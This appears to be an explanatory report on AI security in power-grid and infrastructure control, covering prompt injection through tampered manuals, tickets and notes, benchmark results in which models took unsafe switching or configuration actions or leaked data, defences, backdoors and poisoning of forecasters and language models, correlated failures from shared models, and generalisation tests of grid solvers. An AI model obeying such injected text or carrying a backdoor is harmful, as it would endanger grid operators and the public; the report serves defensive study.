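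Databases had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Developers solved this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database never interprets the field's contents as part of it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have no equivalent and may never have one. He calls them "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. An assistant that can call other software can be tricked into taking actions as well as giving bad answers.

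### From a tampered manual to an open line

In Thapa and colleagues' hypothetical case of a grid assistant, the attacker tampers with an upstream source, such as a vendor's documentation, and waits for a fault that makes that source relevant. The attacker does not need access to the control system.

When the fault occurs, an engineer asks the assistant what to do. The retrieval software searches for passages about that equipment, finds the tampered one because it covers exactly that subject, and adds it to the prompt. The assistant then recommends a switching action. Thapa and colleagues do not specify the action, but an example from *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) would fit. In that example, an agent receives a tampered work order with an instruction to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. The command has the right format, so software that checks only the format will accept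 it.

The three-bus network from the false-data example shows what such a command could do. The direct line from bus 1 to bus 3 carries 80 MW. If a plausible command opens that line, the 80 MW have to go through bus 2. The flow from bus 1 to bus 2 rises from 50 MW to 130 MW, and the flow from bus 2 to bus 3 rises from 30 MW to 110 MW. If each line can safely carry 100 MW, both are now overloaded.

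An engineer with enough time could run a power-flow calculation and see this, but the hurried operator in the scenario accepts the recommendation. Thapa and colleagues add that other tools and automated workflows may then reuse the false information, which delays containment and complicates recovery.

The tampered passage might contain an instruction to recommend opening the line, or a false claim, such as a wrong rating for the lines that would take the extra flow. Only the instruction is strictly prompt injection. Defences that look only for instructions will miss the false rating, and even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly could pass it on, as could an engineer who trusted the manual.

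### Who can write what the assistant reads

Several test designs list the ways that hostile text could reach an operator's assistant. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) covers the documents that staff use to run communications networks. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) does the same for a simulated nuclear control room, and Rafy does so for a power grid. The table combines their lists and adds who would ordinarily have access.

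| Text | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Tickets and work orders | Field crews and contractors, and in some systems customers or unverified users |
| Alarms and logs | Staff who add notes, and anyone who has taken over a device that generates the messages |
| Vendor manuals and advisories | The vendor, and anyone who imitates it or breaks into its systems |
| Internal procedures | The operator's engineers, and anyone who can get a draft revision into the document store |
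| Device labels and descriptions | Engineers and contractors who configure equipment or edit the equipment database |
| Chat messages | Staff, and anyone posing as a manager or maintenance worker |
| Notices and enquiries from outside | Regulators and the public, and anyone posing as them |
| Output of other AI agents | Whoever controls the other agent or the text it reads |

Operators can't close most of these channels. A utility needs its contractors to file tickets and its engineers to read vendors' safety notices. California ISO's pilot assistant is meant to help with outage requests, which the owners of lines and power plants write.

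### Experiments in industrial settings

Few researchers have tested prompt injection on infrastructure tasks, and the share of attacks that succeeded ranges from almost none to nearly all. An early study, *Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid* (2024), identified injecting bad data and extracting specialist knowledge as the main threats. Most of the useful measurements date from 2026.

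Shayoni and colleagues gave three small open models a legitimate task, such as investigating lost data packets, and a ticket, alert or other document. The model then chose one mock tool to use, and the main unsafe choice was to change a network's configuration without approval. With no defence, 82.5% of 240 attack runs ended in an unsafe action. The half of the attacks that bluntly told the model to ignore policy succeeded 67.5% of the time, while the half that imitated approvals, emergencies or vendor authority succeeded 97.5% of the time. An attacker who knows how a utility's change requests are normally worded would therefore have an advantage over one who only knows common tricks.

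Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, tested injection attacks on five models that generated compliance and maintenance documents from synthetic source files. For example, the models turned sensor logs and technicians' notes into work orders, or a supplier's safety data sheet into a hazard summary. The attacks succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials, but the rate varied widely by model. It was between 83% and 90% for three small open models, 55.8% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for a Claude Sonnet model, whose version the paper gives as both 4.6 and 5.

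Attacks that tried to replace true information with false information worked best in all six tasks, working in 97% of trials on maintenance work orders. They succeeded in every trial on GPT-4o and in 45% on Claude, which resisted nearly all other attacks. Watson and colleagues suggest that a request to correct a value looks like ordinary use, unlike an order to abandon the task. Instructions hidden in a source document, the more likely route for an outsider, succeeded 57.0% of the time, compared with 73.2% for instructions added to the end of the prompt.

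Watson and colleagues scored the outputs by searching for known marker text, which may overstate some of these rates. If a model quotes a false price only to say that it ignored it, a search for the price could count the warning as a successful attack. In one trial, though, a warning was a real leak, because Claude printed the suspicious confidential reference it had found in a document.

Lee and colleagues ran the tests with the most operational detail, in a simulated nuclear control room. Five agents with different roles ran the plant, and high-impact actions needed approval from a simple program standing in for a human. Attackers sent up to ten messages per session. The researchers replayed the same 149 recorded sessions against four frontier models, and counted an attack as successful only if the simulator showed that the plant had lost a critical safety function. This happened in 8.7%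 to 12.1% of sessions (about 13 to 18 of the 149).

No session defeated all four models, but a third of the sessions defeated at least one. Adding the same guardrails, or an agent acting as safety adviser, made some models safer and others less safe. An operator that changes its model therefore can't assume earlier test results still hold. The rates come from an abstract text simulator and a fixed set of attacks, some of which the researchers had developed against one model, so they are neither worst cases nor estimates for a real plant.

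In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) combined injected text with false measurements that mislead a state estimator, using a simulated local grid with 26 solar installations. An AI agent decided whether to approve the operators' requests to export more power, which can push the voltage above its safe limit. The attacker falsified the installations' data so that the estimated voltage looked safe. In some runs, the attacker also added a note, supposedly from a company that manages the installations, saying that verification was not required.

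A script that trusted the estimate approved all 29 unsafe requests. Without the note, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 caused no violations, because they usually read independent meters and noticed the discrepancy. With the note, Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all in the wrong place, and Opus approved none. The note could do harm because it discouraged reading the independent meters, the only check that exposed the false data. The Claude models did much better than the small open models did in other tests, but the attack was a single mild note, and zero failures in 29 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of around 10%.

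In Rafy's own grid experiment, 84.2% of the actions proposed under attack were unsafe. These proposals came from a random generator that Rafy had set to make 84% of them unsafe, so the figure doesn't measure how a language model behaves under attack.

These experiments suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal. The small open models are old by the standards of late 2026, but they are still relevant because a utility that wants to keep its documents on its own computers may well choose a model of that size.

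### What larger general tests add

General tests of AI agents are much larger. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, such as sorting email or fixing code. In most scenarios, the attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

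These are rates per attempt. At 0.5%, an attacker succeeds about once in 200 attempts, and someone who can file tickets every day could make that many. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so the attackers did not seem to be running out of ideas.

Models used in infrastructure have the same underlying weakness because they process text in the same way. Attackers could probably conceal their attacks there too, so a control-room operator who sees only the final answer may have no sign that anything is wrong. The success rates are less applicable, because competitors could see the conversation before the point of injection, knew which action they had to trigger and could watch the agent's response. An outsider attacking a utility would usually have to guess all of this, and Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for attacks limited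 to a single turn. Longer attacks, like those on the simulated nuclear plant, could succeed more often.

Benchmark tasks can also make a defence look better than it would be in fault diagnosis. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that in most agent benchmarks, the user's request alone determines what the agent should do next. An agent can then ignore everything in a retrieved document that looks like an instruction and still complete its task. In fault diagnosis, the right next step can depend on the latest readings and on a switching procedure, which consists of instructions. A defence that makes an assistant ignore those instructions would keep it safe but leave it unable to do the task.

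### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is a filter that scans incoming text for signs of an attack. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), filtering alone cut the attacks' success rate from 73.2% to 41.0%, and adding further defences brought it down to 8.7%. The filter caught obvious attempts but missed those that resembled harmless content. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

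Filters can also stop legitimate work. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences on banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. The table gives the results for an agent based on GPT-4o, under the attack that worked best against the undefended agent.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 85.0% | 57.7% |
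| Filter that stops the task (DeBERTa) | 3.6% | 40.0% | 19.8% |
| Repeating the user's request after the document | 17.6% | 90.0% | 58.2% |
| Marking documents as untrusted | 0.3% | 62.5% | 61.0% |
| AgentVisor | 0.7% | 85.0% | 63.8% |

With the filter, the agent failed to complete more than half of its ordinary tasks even when nobody was attacking it. Control-room staff would probably switch off such a tool. Marking documents as untrusted interfered less with ordinary tasks and stopped more attacks here, but its effectiveness varies. In Shayoni and colleagues' tests, it left 18.3% of attack runs unsafe on average, and 48.8% for one of the three models, Qwen2.5-7B.

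Another approach is to train models to rank instructions by source, so that the developer's instructions outrank the user's and both outrank anything in a retrieved document. This could suit infrastructure better than a filter because the model can still use the document. But training only makes the model more likely to follow the ranking and doesn't guarantee that it will. All 13 models in the competition proved vulnerable, including Meta's SecAlign-70B, which comes from a line of work that trains models to resist injection. Shayoni and colleagues describe this kind of training but did not test it, and there seems to be no good measurement of how much it reduces a model's ability to complete infrastructure tasks.

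Developers can also write the ranking into the prompt, but models don't always obey it. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested five model configurations with a trusted policy against sharing personal details and an untrusted memo claiming that a form required them. Across 120 calls, the models disclosed protected details 66.7% of the time with no restriction and 26.7% under the strictest policy. Under that policy, the two DeepSeek configurations disclosed nothing, but the three Claude configurations disclosed protected details in 8 of 18 calls.

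Written rules worked better in Xia's grid test, where putting the checking procedure in the prompt eliminated the violations that the false note had caused. The procedure's effect on useful work varied by model. When requests were safe and there was no attack, Opus allowed 68% of the requested extra power without the procedure and 59% with it, while Sonnet allowed 76% without it and 82% with it.

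Other designs limit what untrusted text can make the model do, even if the text fools it. David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant that reads a contractor's ticket could then do only what the contractor could.

CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, splits the work between two models. One turns the user's request into a plan without access to untrusted text. The other extracts information from the untrusted text but cannot call tools. A manual could still supply a false value, but it could not add a step to the plan. This design is difficult to use for fault diagnosis because the engineer often can't specify the steps until someone has read the manual.

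AgentVisor lets the agent read everything but has a second model check each action before it happens. The checking model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a cleaned-up record of earlier steps, but not the retrieved documents, so hidden instructions cannot reach it directly. It checks whether the tool suits the assistant's role, whether the action serves the user's request, and whether details such as the recipient of a message match what the user specified. If a check fails, the checking model returns an explanation of the problem and the agent tries once more.

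Ying and colleagues report that, across all their tests, 0.65% of attacks succeeded and task completion fell by an average of 1.45%. Much of that task completion depends on giving the agent a second attempt. When the researchers made AgentVisor simply block suspicious actions, the agent completed only 13.3% of tasks under attacks hidden in documents. But AgentVisor does not check the revised action before the agent carries it out. That may be acceptable for an email, but a grid operator would want the check repeated before a switching command. AgentVisor also raised the average time for a task without an attack from 6.5 to 9.1 seconds, a delay that is easier to accept in advisory work than in fast control.

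The attacks in these comparisons were mostly fixed and written by hand. Defences generally do much worse when attackers adapt. Dziemian and colleagues note that newer attacks easily get past defences that had reported an attack success rate of zero. In *IterInject* (2026), 616 of 635 successful attacks worked only after the attacker had refined the first version.

A stricter safeguard is to stop language models from deciding what is authorized. Shayoni and colleagues tested a gate that allows a configuration change only if a separate, trusted record shows an approval for that exact change, on that device, at that time. It blocked all 240 attacks and allowed every approved change, whereas a rule against all configuration changes blocked the approved ones too. The gate's perfect score was nearly guaranteed, because the attacks had no matching approval and the attacker could not alter the record.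 The same property makes the design attractive, because its safety doesn't depend on how persuasive the text is. For transmission control rooms, *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) proposes a similar design, in which the model can only request actions from an approved list and an operator must approve any that have side effects.

Gates of this kind work when the assistant has to request the action. In Thapa and colleagues' scenario, the assistant only gives advice, and the operator who carries it out may have full authority to open the line. The gate would then receive a valid command from an authorised person. To catch the error, someone has to compare the manual's claim with a source the attacker could not have altered. Watson and colleagues recommend the same kind of cross-checking for generated documents.

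## Tampered models, and failures shared by many operators

The attacks described so far change a model's inputs. An attacker can also tamper with the model itself, perhaps months before a utility installs it. Poisoning means tampering with a model's training data or parameters. A backdoor is tampering that takes effect only when a particular input, the trigger, appears. Many operators reuse the same models, so tampering or an accidental flaw in one model could mislead all the operators that use it at once.

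### How a backdoor gets in

Language-model developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Forecasting models learn from long records of sensor readings, so someone who can edit those records can influence a model without access to the model itself. An attacker can also upload doctored weights for others to download. *BadTime* (2025) considers a company that outsources the training of its forecasting model. The contractor returns a model with a backdoor, and someone later triggers the backdoor by tampering with a few sensors or meters.

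Even if a utility starts with a clean model, fine-tuning it on tampered records can add a backdoor. California ISO's assistant, for example, learned from past outages, and outside companies write the outage requests. A supplier's update can also replace a model that passed the utility's tests with one that has a backdoor.

Ordinary validation would probably miss it. Testers run the model on past data and average the errors. If a share q of the test inputs contains the trigger, the average is

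(1 − q) × normal error + q × error with the trigger

An attacker chooses a trigger that doesn't occur naturally, so q is zero and the second term vanishes, however large the error is.

Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, show how a forecaster can learn both behaviours at once. With enough data, a forecaster trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of what followed similar histories. Suppose an attacker inserts a trigger into some histories and adds a change Δ to the readings that follow. For a history X that contains the trigger, the forecast is then

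f(X) = E[Y | X] + E[Δ | X]

Here Y is what would naturally have followed, and E[… | X] means the average over histories like X. For any history without the trigger, the Δ term is zero. Adding clean data doesn't dilute the change, because the average for triggered histories doesn't include clean ones.

### Backdoors in forecasters, and their effect on a simulated grid

Obioma and colleagues trained six kinds of forecasting model on five datasets of road traffic, weather and electricity use. In an attack called BackTime, the attacker altered 30% of the series in each dataset, with tampering that began at 3% of the time steps. When the trigger was present, 79.5% of forecasts for the altered series were closer to the attacker's false future than to the true one, compared with 15.1% when it was absent.

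The training examples overlapped and each covered 24 time steps, so a single false reading appeared in 24 of them. Tampering with three per cent of a series, or about one step in every 33, would therefore put false data in most of its examples if the changes were evenly spaced. In some cases, the attack also reduced accuracy on inputs without the trigger. On electricity data, the poisoned models had an average error of 611 on these inputs, compared with 369 for models trained on the clean series. A utility might not notice, since it would have no clean series to train a comparison model on.

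Success rates can also overstate the effect of poisoning. In another attack, TDBA, 54.0% of triggered forecasts were closer to the attacker's target, but so were 48.9% of those from models trained without poisoned data. The trigger was mostly acting as an ordinary adversarial perturbation.

*Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) simulated how a backdoor in a forecasting model affects the grid. In its local networks of 13 to 123 buses, software schedules batteries and other equipment using forecasts of local resources such as solar power. In the task that minimised operating cost, schedules based on a clean model's forecasts cost 1.3% more than the best possible schedule. Triggering the backdoor raised this to 18.5%, and the rate of voltage violations rose from 0.07% to 0.28%. On normal inputs, the backdoored model's average error was only about 6% higher than the clean model's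 on the 33-bus network. Two anomaly detectors did no better than guessing.

In one case, the backdoored model forecast too much solar power. The batteries didn't charge enough beforehand, so the network had to buy electricity at peak prices and cut back electric vehicle charging. When the researchers assumed the network couldn't cut back charging, the software found no schedule within the limits. They describe this as a severe security failure, but they didn't simulate a blackout.

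Both groups mainly attacked forecasters trained from scratch, so the results may not carry over to pretrained models such as TimesFM. Learned grid solvers may be vulnerable too. *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (Agah, 2025) examines how poisoned training data affects three solver designs for optimal power flow under the DC approximation.

### A few hundred documents

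Surprisingly few documents can poison a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. At every model size, 250 of these documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

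The researchers also fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests only when a trigger appeared. The models otherwise behaved normally. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. A utility therefore can't rely on a large volume of clean records to cancel out a small number of poisoned ones.

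Gibberish is easy to notice, though, and a control-room attacker would want something subtler, such as a plausible but wrong switching step. Souly and colleagues did not test behaviour that complex, and they did not show that a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the further training developers normally do before release. In one of their experiments, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German.

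### Cleaning the training data

Defences designed for other kinds of model transfer poorly to forecasting. In *TimeGuard*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted 13 of them, and most failed. An attacker usually alters only some of the series, so even a tampered training example is mostly clean, which makes filters that assess each example as a whole less effective. The methods that partly worked needed some data already known to be clean.

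The equation for the triggered forecast suggests a better approach. An attacker can vary the trigger, but the false futures must share some average change for the model to learn one. Obioma and colleagues' defence, SafeTime, searches for unusual movements that recur more than the daily cycle would explain. It then replaces the training targets of each suspicious series with estimates from the other series. This reduced the BackTime trigger's effect on the success rate from 64.4 percentage points to 1.3.

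On weather data under a different attack, SafeTime wrongly flagged nine of the 15 clean series, and the model's normal error tripled. An attacker who knew how SafeTime worked got past it by tampering with only one of 321 electricity series, and the trigger still raised the attack's success rate for that series by about 50 percentage points. SafeTime also needs the training data, so a utility could use it before fine-tuning but not on downloaded weights.

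### How sharing changes the odds

Suppose ten utilities each use a forecasting model that is badly wrong in 1% of hours. If the errors are independent, the probability that all ten are badly wrong in the same hour is 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively never. If one shared flaw causes every error, the probability is 1%, or about 88 hours a year. Even if the shared flaw causes only a tenth of each model's errors, all ten fail together for about nine hours a year.

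Sharing a forecast also affects the size of the shortfall. If ten utilities like Santee Cooper each make an independent error of 300 MW, some will have too much power and some too little, and the typical imbalance across the group is √10 × 300, or about 950 MW. If they all rely on the same forecast and it is 300 MW too low, the group is 3,000 MW short and no member has spare power to share.

Real models share some, but not all, of their errors. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten AI weather models with very different designs. About 50% of the variance in forecast errors was common to the models on day one, rising to about 60% by day five. If the other 40% on day five were independent, averaging the ten forecasts would leave 0.6 + 0.4/10 = 64% of the variance, and the typical error would fall by only 20%. With fully independent errors,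 it would fall by 68%.

Shared training data probably explains part of this, but all ten models also started from the same analysis, and some weather is hard for any model to predict. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) similarly argues that whether AI models in general agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect anyway.

The choice of measure also matters for language models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. It measures error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Two models that answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without sharing a flaw. The result is still a reason not to assume that models from different suppliers make independent errors.

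Some flaws in shared data do little damage. Many AI weather models, including GraphCast, are trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. Christensen, Barker and colleagues (2026) found in *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* that on about 7% of dates in 2014–16, ERA5 was up to about 5 °C too warm over the Ethiopian Highlands at 06:00 UTC. Surface reports from the wrong time caused the error. It had little effect on GraphCast, which lost a small amount of skill in the region.

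Averaging may explain why. If nothing in GraphCast's input indicates which mornings are affected, it would learn to add at most the average error, 0.07 × 5 = 0.35 °C. A backdoor is more harmful because the trigger indicates exactly when to apply the change.

### From a bad forecast to a wider outage

Thapa and colleagues describe a possible cascade in which a poisoned forecast leads to a dispatch error, relays disconnect overloaded lines, and several systems fail. Observations or simulations support only parts of that chain.

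| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| One change makes several models' forecasts worse | Observed in ECMWF's tests, where a new analysis degraded three of five AI models |
| A bad forecast leads to costly schedules and voltage violations | Simulated by Chen and colleagues on local networks |
| Many operators make the same dispatch error together | Argued |
| Lines overload, relays disconnect them, and the flow overloads other lines | Observed in ordinary blackouts, argued for AI errors |
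| The outage disrupts water, communications and other services | Observed in ordinary blackouts, argued for AI errors |

The third step is the weakest, because grid operators keep reserves and correct their forecasts during the day. A shared error would have to be large, or arrive late, to overwhelm these safeguards. If one did, the disruption could also affect the tools needed for recovery because, as Pendleton and colleagues point out, AI itself depends on power, water and telecommunications.

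Thapa and colleagues describe the empirical evidence on this kind of spread as sparse. Of their 226 sources, 23 address it, but they caution that this low count reflects how much has been published, not how often failures happen.

### The case for sharing a model

A shared model may still be the better choice if it is more accurate. Suppose each of the ten utilities could build its own forecaster, but each would be wrong in 3% of hours instead of the shared model's 1%. Together, the utilities would have about 2,600 utility-hours of bad forecasts a year, compared with about 880 with the shared model. But five or more independent forecasters would be wrong at once for only about one hour in 20 years, whereas the shared model could mislead all ten utilities for 88 hours every year. Sharing is better if the damage comes from many small losses, but worse if it comes mainly from rare hours when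 nobody has power to spare.

An individual utility has little reason to consider the damage from failures shared by many operators. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker even when the correlated failures leave everyone worse off.

Sharing also makes testing and repair easier. The ERA5 error appears in data from as early as 1980, and Christensen and colleagues found it by comparing ERA5 with GraphCast's forecasts. Correcting ERA5 itself would help every developer who retrains on it. ECMWF's additional fine-tuning of AIFS reached users in a single release. Teams with private models would each have to find and fix the problems in their own.

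### Signatures, records, updates and suppliers

A signed model file protects against a swapped download. The developer calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The operator recalculates the fingerprint and checks it against the signature using the developer's public key. The check fails if even one parameter has changed. But the signature would still be valid if the developer had unknowingly trained the model on 250 poisoned documents.

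Provenance records list a model's data sources, earlier versions and other components. A utility can't use them to detect a hidden backdoor, but once someone finds one, it can quickly check whether it uses the affected model. Thapa and colleagues stress that signatures and inventories show where a model came from and whether anyone has altered it, but not whether it behaves safely. They also describe the tools for AI inventories as immature.

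Staged updates limit how many sites a bad version can reach before someone notices. They work best against flaws that appear in normal use. If an update causes errors in 1% of hours, a 30-day trial at one site should produce about seven hours with errors. A backdoor would cause no errors unless the attacker triggered it during the trial, and a patient attacker would wait until the update had reached every site.

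Using several suppliers should help more against a backdoor in one company's weights than against ordinary errors, since a rival's model is unlikely to respond to the same trigger unless both were trained on the same poisoned data. Garg and colleagues' results suggest that a utility should ask what data a second model was trained on and what input it uses, as well as who made it. A simple forecaster trained only on the utility's own meter readings might be less accurate on most days but have fewer flaws in common with the main model. Both could still fail together if they used readings from the same falsified meters.

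## Power-grid models outside their training conditions

A pretrained model can also fail without tampering when an operator's grid differs from the grids in the model's training data. Utilities take lines out for repair, build new ones and connect large new loads, so a model that was accurate last month may not be accurate now. In November 2026, independent researchers tested three pretrained grid solvers, GENCO, GridSFM and LUMINA, on changed grids. Many of the solvers' errors were larger than those of a rough linear approximation that needs no training.

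### Power flow, optimal power flow and the DC approximation

The voltage at each bus of an alternating-current grid has a magnitude and an angle, which describes its timing relative to the other buses. Power also has two parts. Active power, in megawatts (MW), does useful work. Reactive power, in megavars (Mvar), moves back and forth between equipment and the grid and helps to hold up the voltage. In a power-flow calculation, both kinds must balance at every bus i:

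pᵢ = vᵢ Σⱼ vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ)

qᵢ = vᵢ Σⱼ vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the active and reactive power entering the network at bus i, vᵢ is the voltage magnitude, and θᵢⱼ is the difference in voltage angle between buses i and j. G and B depend on the layout and electrical properties of the lines. The usual solution method, Newton–Raphson, corrects a first guess until the equations balance. Optimal power flow is the problem of finding the cheapest generator settings, subject to the same equations.

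The DC approximation, used in the earlier three-bus example, sets every voltage magnitude to 1, ignores resistance and assumes the angle differences are small. The flow on a line is then the angle difference divided by the reactance x. The problem becomes p = Wθ, where the matrix W depends only on each line's weight, 1/x. A computer can solve this very quickly, but the solution doesn't include reactive power or voltage magnitudes. A neural network that is less accurate than the DC approximation is hard to justify.

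### Three pretrained solvers

| Model | Main inputs | Outputs | Pretraining grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENCO | Layout, line properties, loads, known generator settings | Voltage magnitudes and angles, which determine the flows | 100 pieces of larger grids, 100 to 1,000 buses each |
| GridSFM | Layout, line properties, loads, generator costs and limits | Active power and voltage settings for generators | 54 grids, 500 to 4,000 buses |
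| LUMINA | Layout, loads, generator costs and limits | Generator outputs and all voltages | 10 grids, 14 to about 13,700 buses |

GENCO comes from IBM Research, Hydro-Québec and several universities. After each internal step, the software calculates the remaining power imbalance at every bus and uses it in the next step. Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2026) report in *GENCO* that the software solves power flows on large grids up to 30 times as fast as Newton–Raphson. A version for optimal power flow was up to 81 times as fast as a conventional solver.

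In *GridSFM*, Bhan, Yang and colleagues (2026), at Microsoft and elsewhere, report a "zero-shot" cost error of 2.45%. They measured this under new operating conditions on the same 54 grids they had used for pretraining, so it is weak evidence of the model's accuracy on a new grid. For new grids, they recommend fine-tuning.

LUMINA comes from a team led by Argonne National Laboratory. Jin, Song and colleagues (2026) used it in *LUMINA* to compare network designs and training methods for optimal power flow. An earlier paper on the project, *LUMINA* (2026), defines a foundation model as one that supports zero-shot transfer and fast adaptation to new cases. That definition makes it fair to test these models on grids they were not trained on.

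Jolotia and Pareek (2026), in *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow*, tested all three models outside their training conditions. They changed the lines of familiar grids, raised the load, and tried unseen grids. They tested GENCO on power flow and the other two on optimal power flow. They used solutions from conventional solvers as the correct answers and also ran the DC approximation on the same samples. For GENCO, they compared the pretrained model with versions fine-tuned on 1,000 to 250,000 solved cases from a 118-bus grid.

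### Lines removed and added

For the first test, Jolotia and Pareek drew 1,000 new samples from the 118-bus grid and 500 from a 2,000-bus grid. They removed one line, removed three to five lines, or added one. The added line ran alongside an existing one, between buses two steps apart, or between buses at least seven steps apart. They chose changes in which the line in question carried about 60% or 90% of its rating, and kept only grids that stayed within their voltage limits and for which a conventional solver could find a valid optimal power flow.

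Removing lines multiplied fine-tuned GENCO's error near the change by up to 5.5. Adding a line multiplied it by up to 20, although it stayed below the DC approximation's error in every case. Without fine-tuning, GENCO was always worse than the DC approximation. The error on the unchanged grid kept falling up to 250,000 fine-tuning samples, but with added lines it levelled off at about 10,000. Even with 250,000 samples, the error with added lines was more than ten times the error on the unchanged grid.

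Puech and colleagues' own tests also suggest that GENCO copes fairly well when components are removed. They trained it on a 2,000-bus grid with up to two components out of service and tested it with as many as 20 out. Its median error was about a third of the DC error with one component out and about two-thirds with 20 out.

GridSFM's difficulty with added lines was easier to miss. Jolotia and Pareek calculated the power flow that its generator settings would produce on the 2,000-bus grid. They then measured how far generators would exceed their reactive-power limits, as a percentage of each generator's range. On the unchanged grid, the excess was a seventh of that from DC settings. After removals, it stayed below 10% at the three generators nearest the change. But when they added a short line that carried 90% of its rating, the excess rose from 23% to 482%. A generator with a reactive range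 of 100 Mvar would have to go 482 Mvar past its limit. No real generator could do that, so the grid would not settle at the model's voltage settings.

GridSFM's cost error remained at 1.1% throughout. The cost formula counts only active power, so it cannot register a reactive-power failure of any size.

On the 118-bus grid, LUMINA's error in generator output rose by a factor of up to 3.5 after four lines went out. It rose to the level of the DC error after heavily loaded lines were added.

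### Why added lines fall outside the training data

Developers usually vary a grid's layout by removing lines, so each line in the training data has either its normal weight of 1/x or a weight of zero. Any weighted average of these examples gives the line a weight from zero to 1/x. Adding a second identical line doubles the weight to 2/x, and adding a line between two previously unconnected buses gives a positive weight to a pair that has zero weight in every training example. Either change puts the new grid outside the convex hull of the training grids, the set of all their weighted averages, so the model has to extrapolate.

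Jolotia and Pareek prove the same point with matrices, but caution that an argument based on the DC approximation is only indicative for the full equations. The argument also doesn't explain all their findings. They report that GridSFM and LUMINA were trained only on intact grids, so removed and added lines were equally unfamiliar, yet removing lines generally did less harm than adding them.

Some of GridSFM's trouble could come from the code that prepares its data. Peng and Nair (2026), in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, tested whether models gave the same answer when the same grid was stored differently. With GridSFM-Open 1.1, a public release of the model, reordering the rows of the data changed the cost of the predicted schedule by a median of 23.4% of the true optimal cost. They traced much of this change to the data-preparation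 code, including a probable indexing bug. LUMINA's answers didn't depend on row order, but they changed when the researchers swapped the "from" and "to" ends of a line.

An added line also adds a row. If Jolotia and Pareek's copy of GridSFM had the same bug, some of the errors may have come from the file format instead of the physics. Neither paper tests this, and Peng and Nair have not tested a repaired version.

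### Longer lines

Jolotia and Pareek also simulated lines up to ten times as long by multiplying their resistance, reactance and related properties by a factor m. This represents long connections between regions or incorrect line data in a grid database. They lengthened the 12 lines on the 118-bus grid and the 20 lines on the 2,000-bus grid that would most weaken connections across the grid when lengthened.

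At normal length, fine-tuned GENCO's angle error was less than a seventh of the DC approximation's. The two errors were about equal at five times that length, and at ten times, GENCO's was 16.3°, more than double the DC error. GridSFM's error in generator output never exceeded that of the DC approximation, but at eight times the normal length, the power-flow calculation based on GridSFM's settings reached a solution for only 70% of samples.

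LUMINA gave the same generator schedule at every line length, although the best schedule changed as the lines got longer. Jin and colleagues list line properties among its inputs, but Jolotia and Pareek report that the model they tested does not receive a line's resistance, reactance or rating. At normal line length, LUMINA was five times as accurate as the DC approximation, but at six times that length, its error was 1.8 times that of the approximation.

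Lengthening a line looks like a partial outage, since it reduces the weight from w to w/m. The averaging argument therefore gives a limit on how much lengthening outage data can cover. Suppose a line is out in a share s of the training examples. Its average weight is (1 − s)w, and this equals w/m only if

s = 1 − 1/m

The average has to match for every line in the lengthened set S, which contains |S| lines. If each example has at most k lines out, the shares can add up to at most k, so

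|S|(1 − 1/m) ≤ k, which gives m ≤ |S|/(|S| − k) when k is less than |S|

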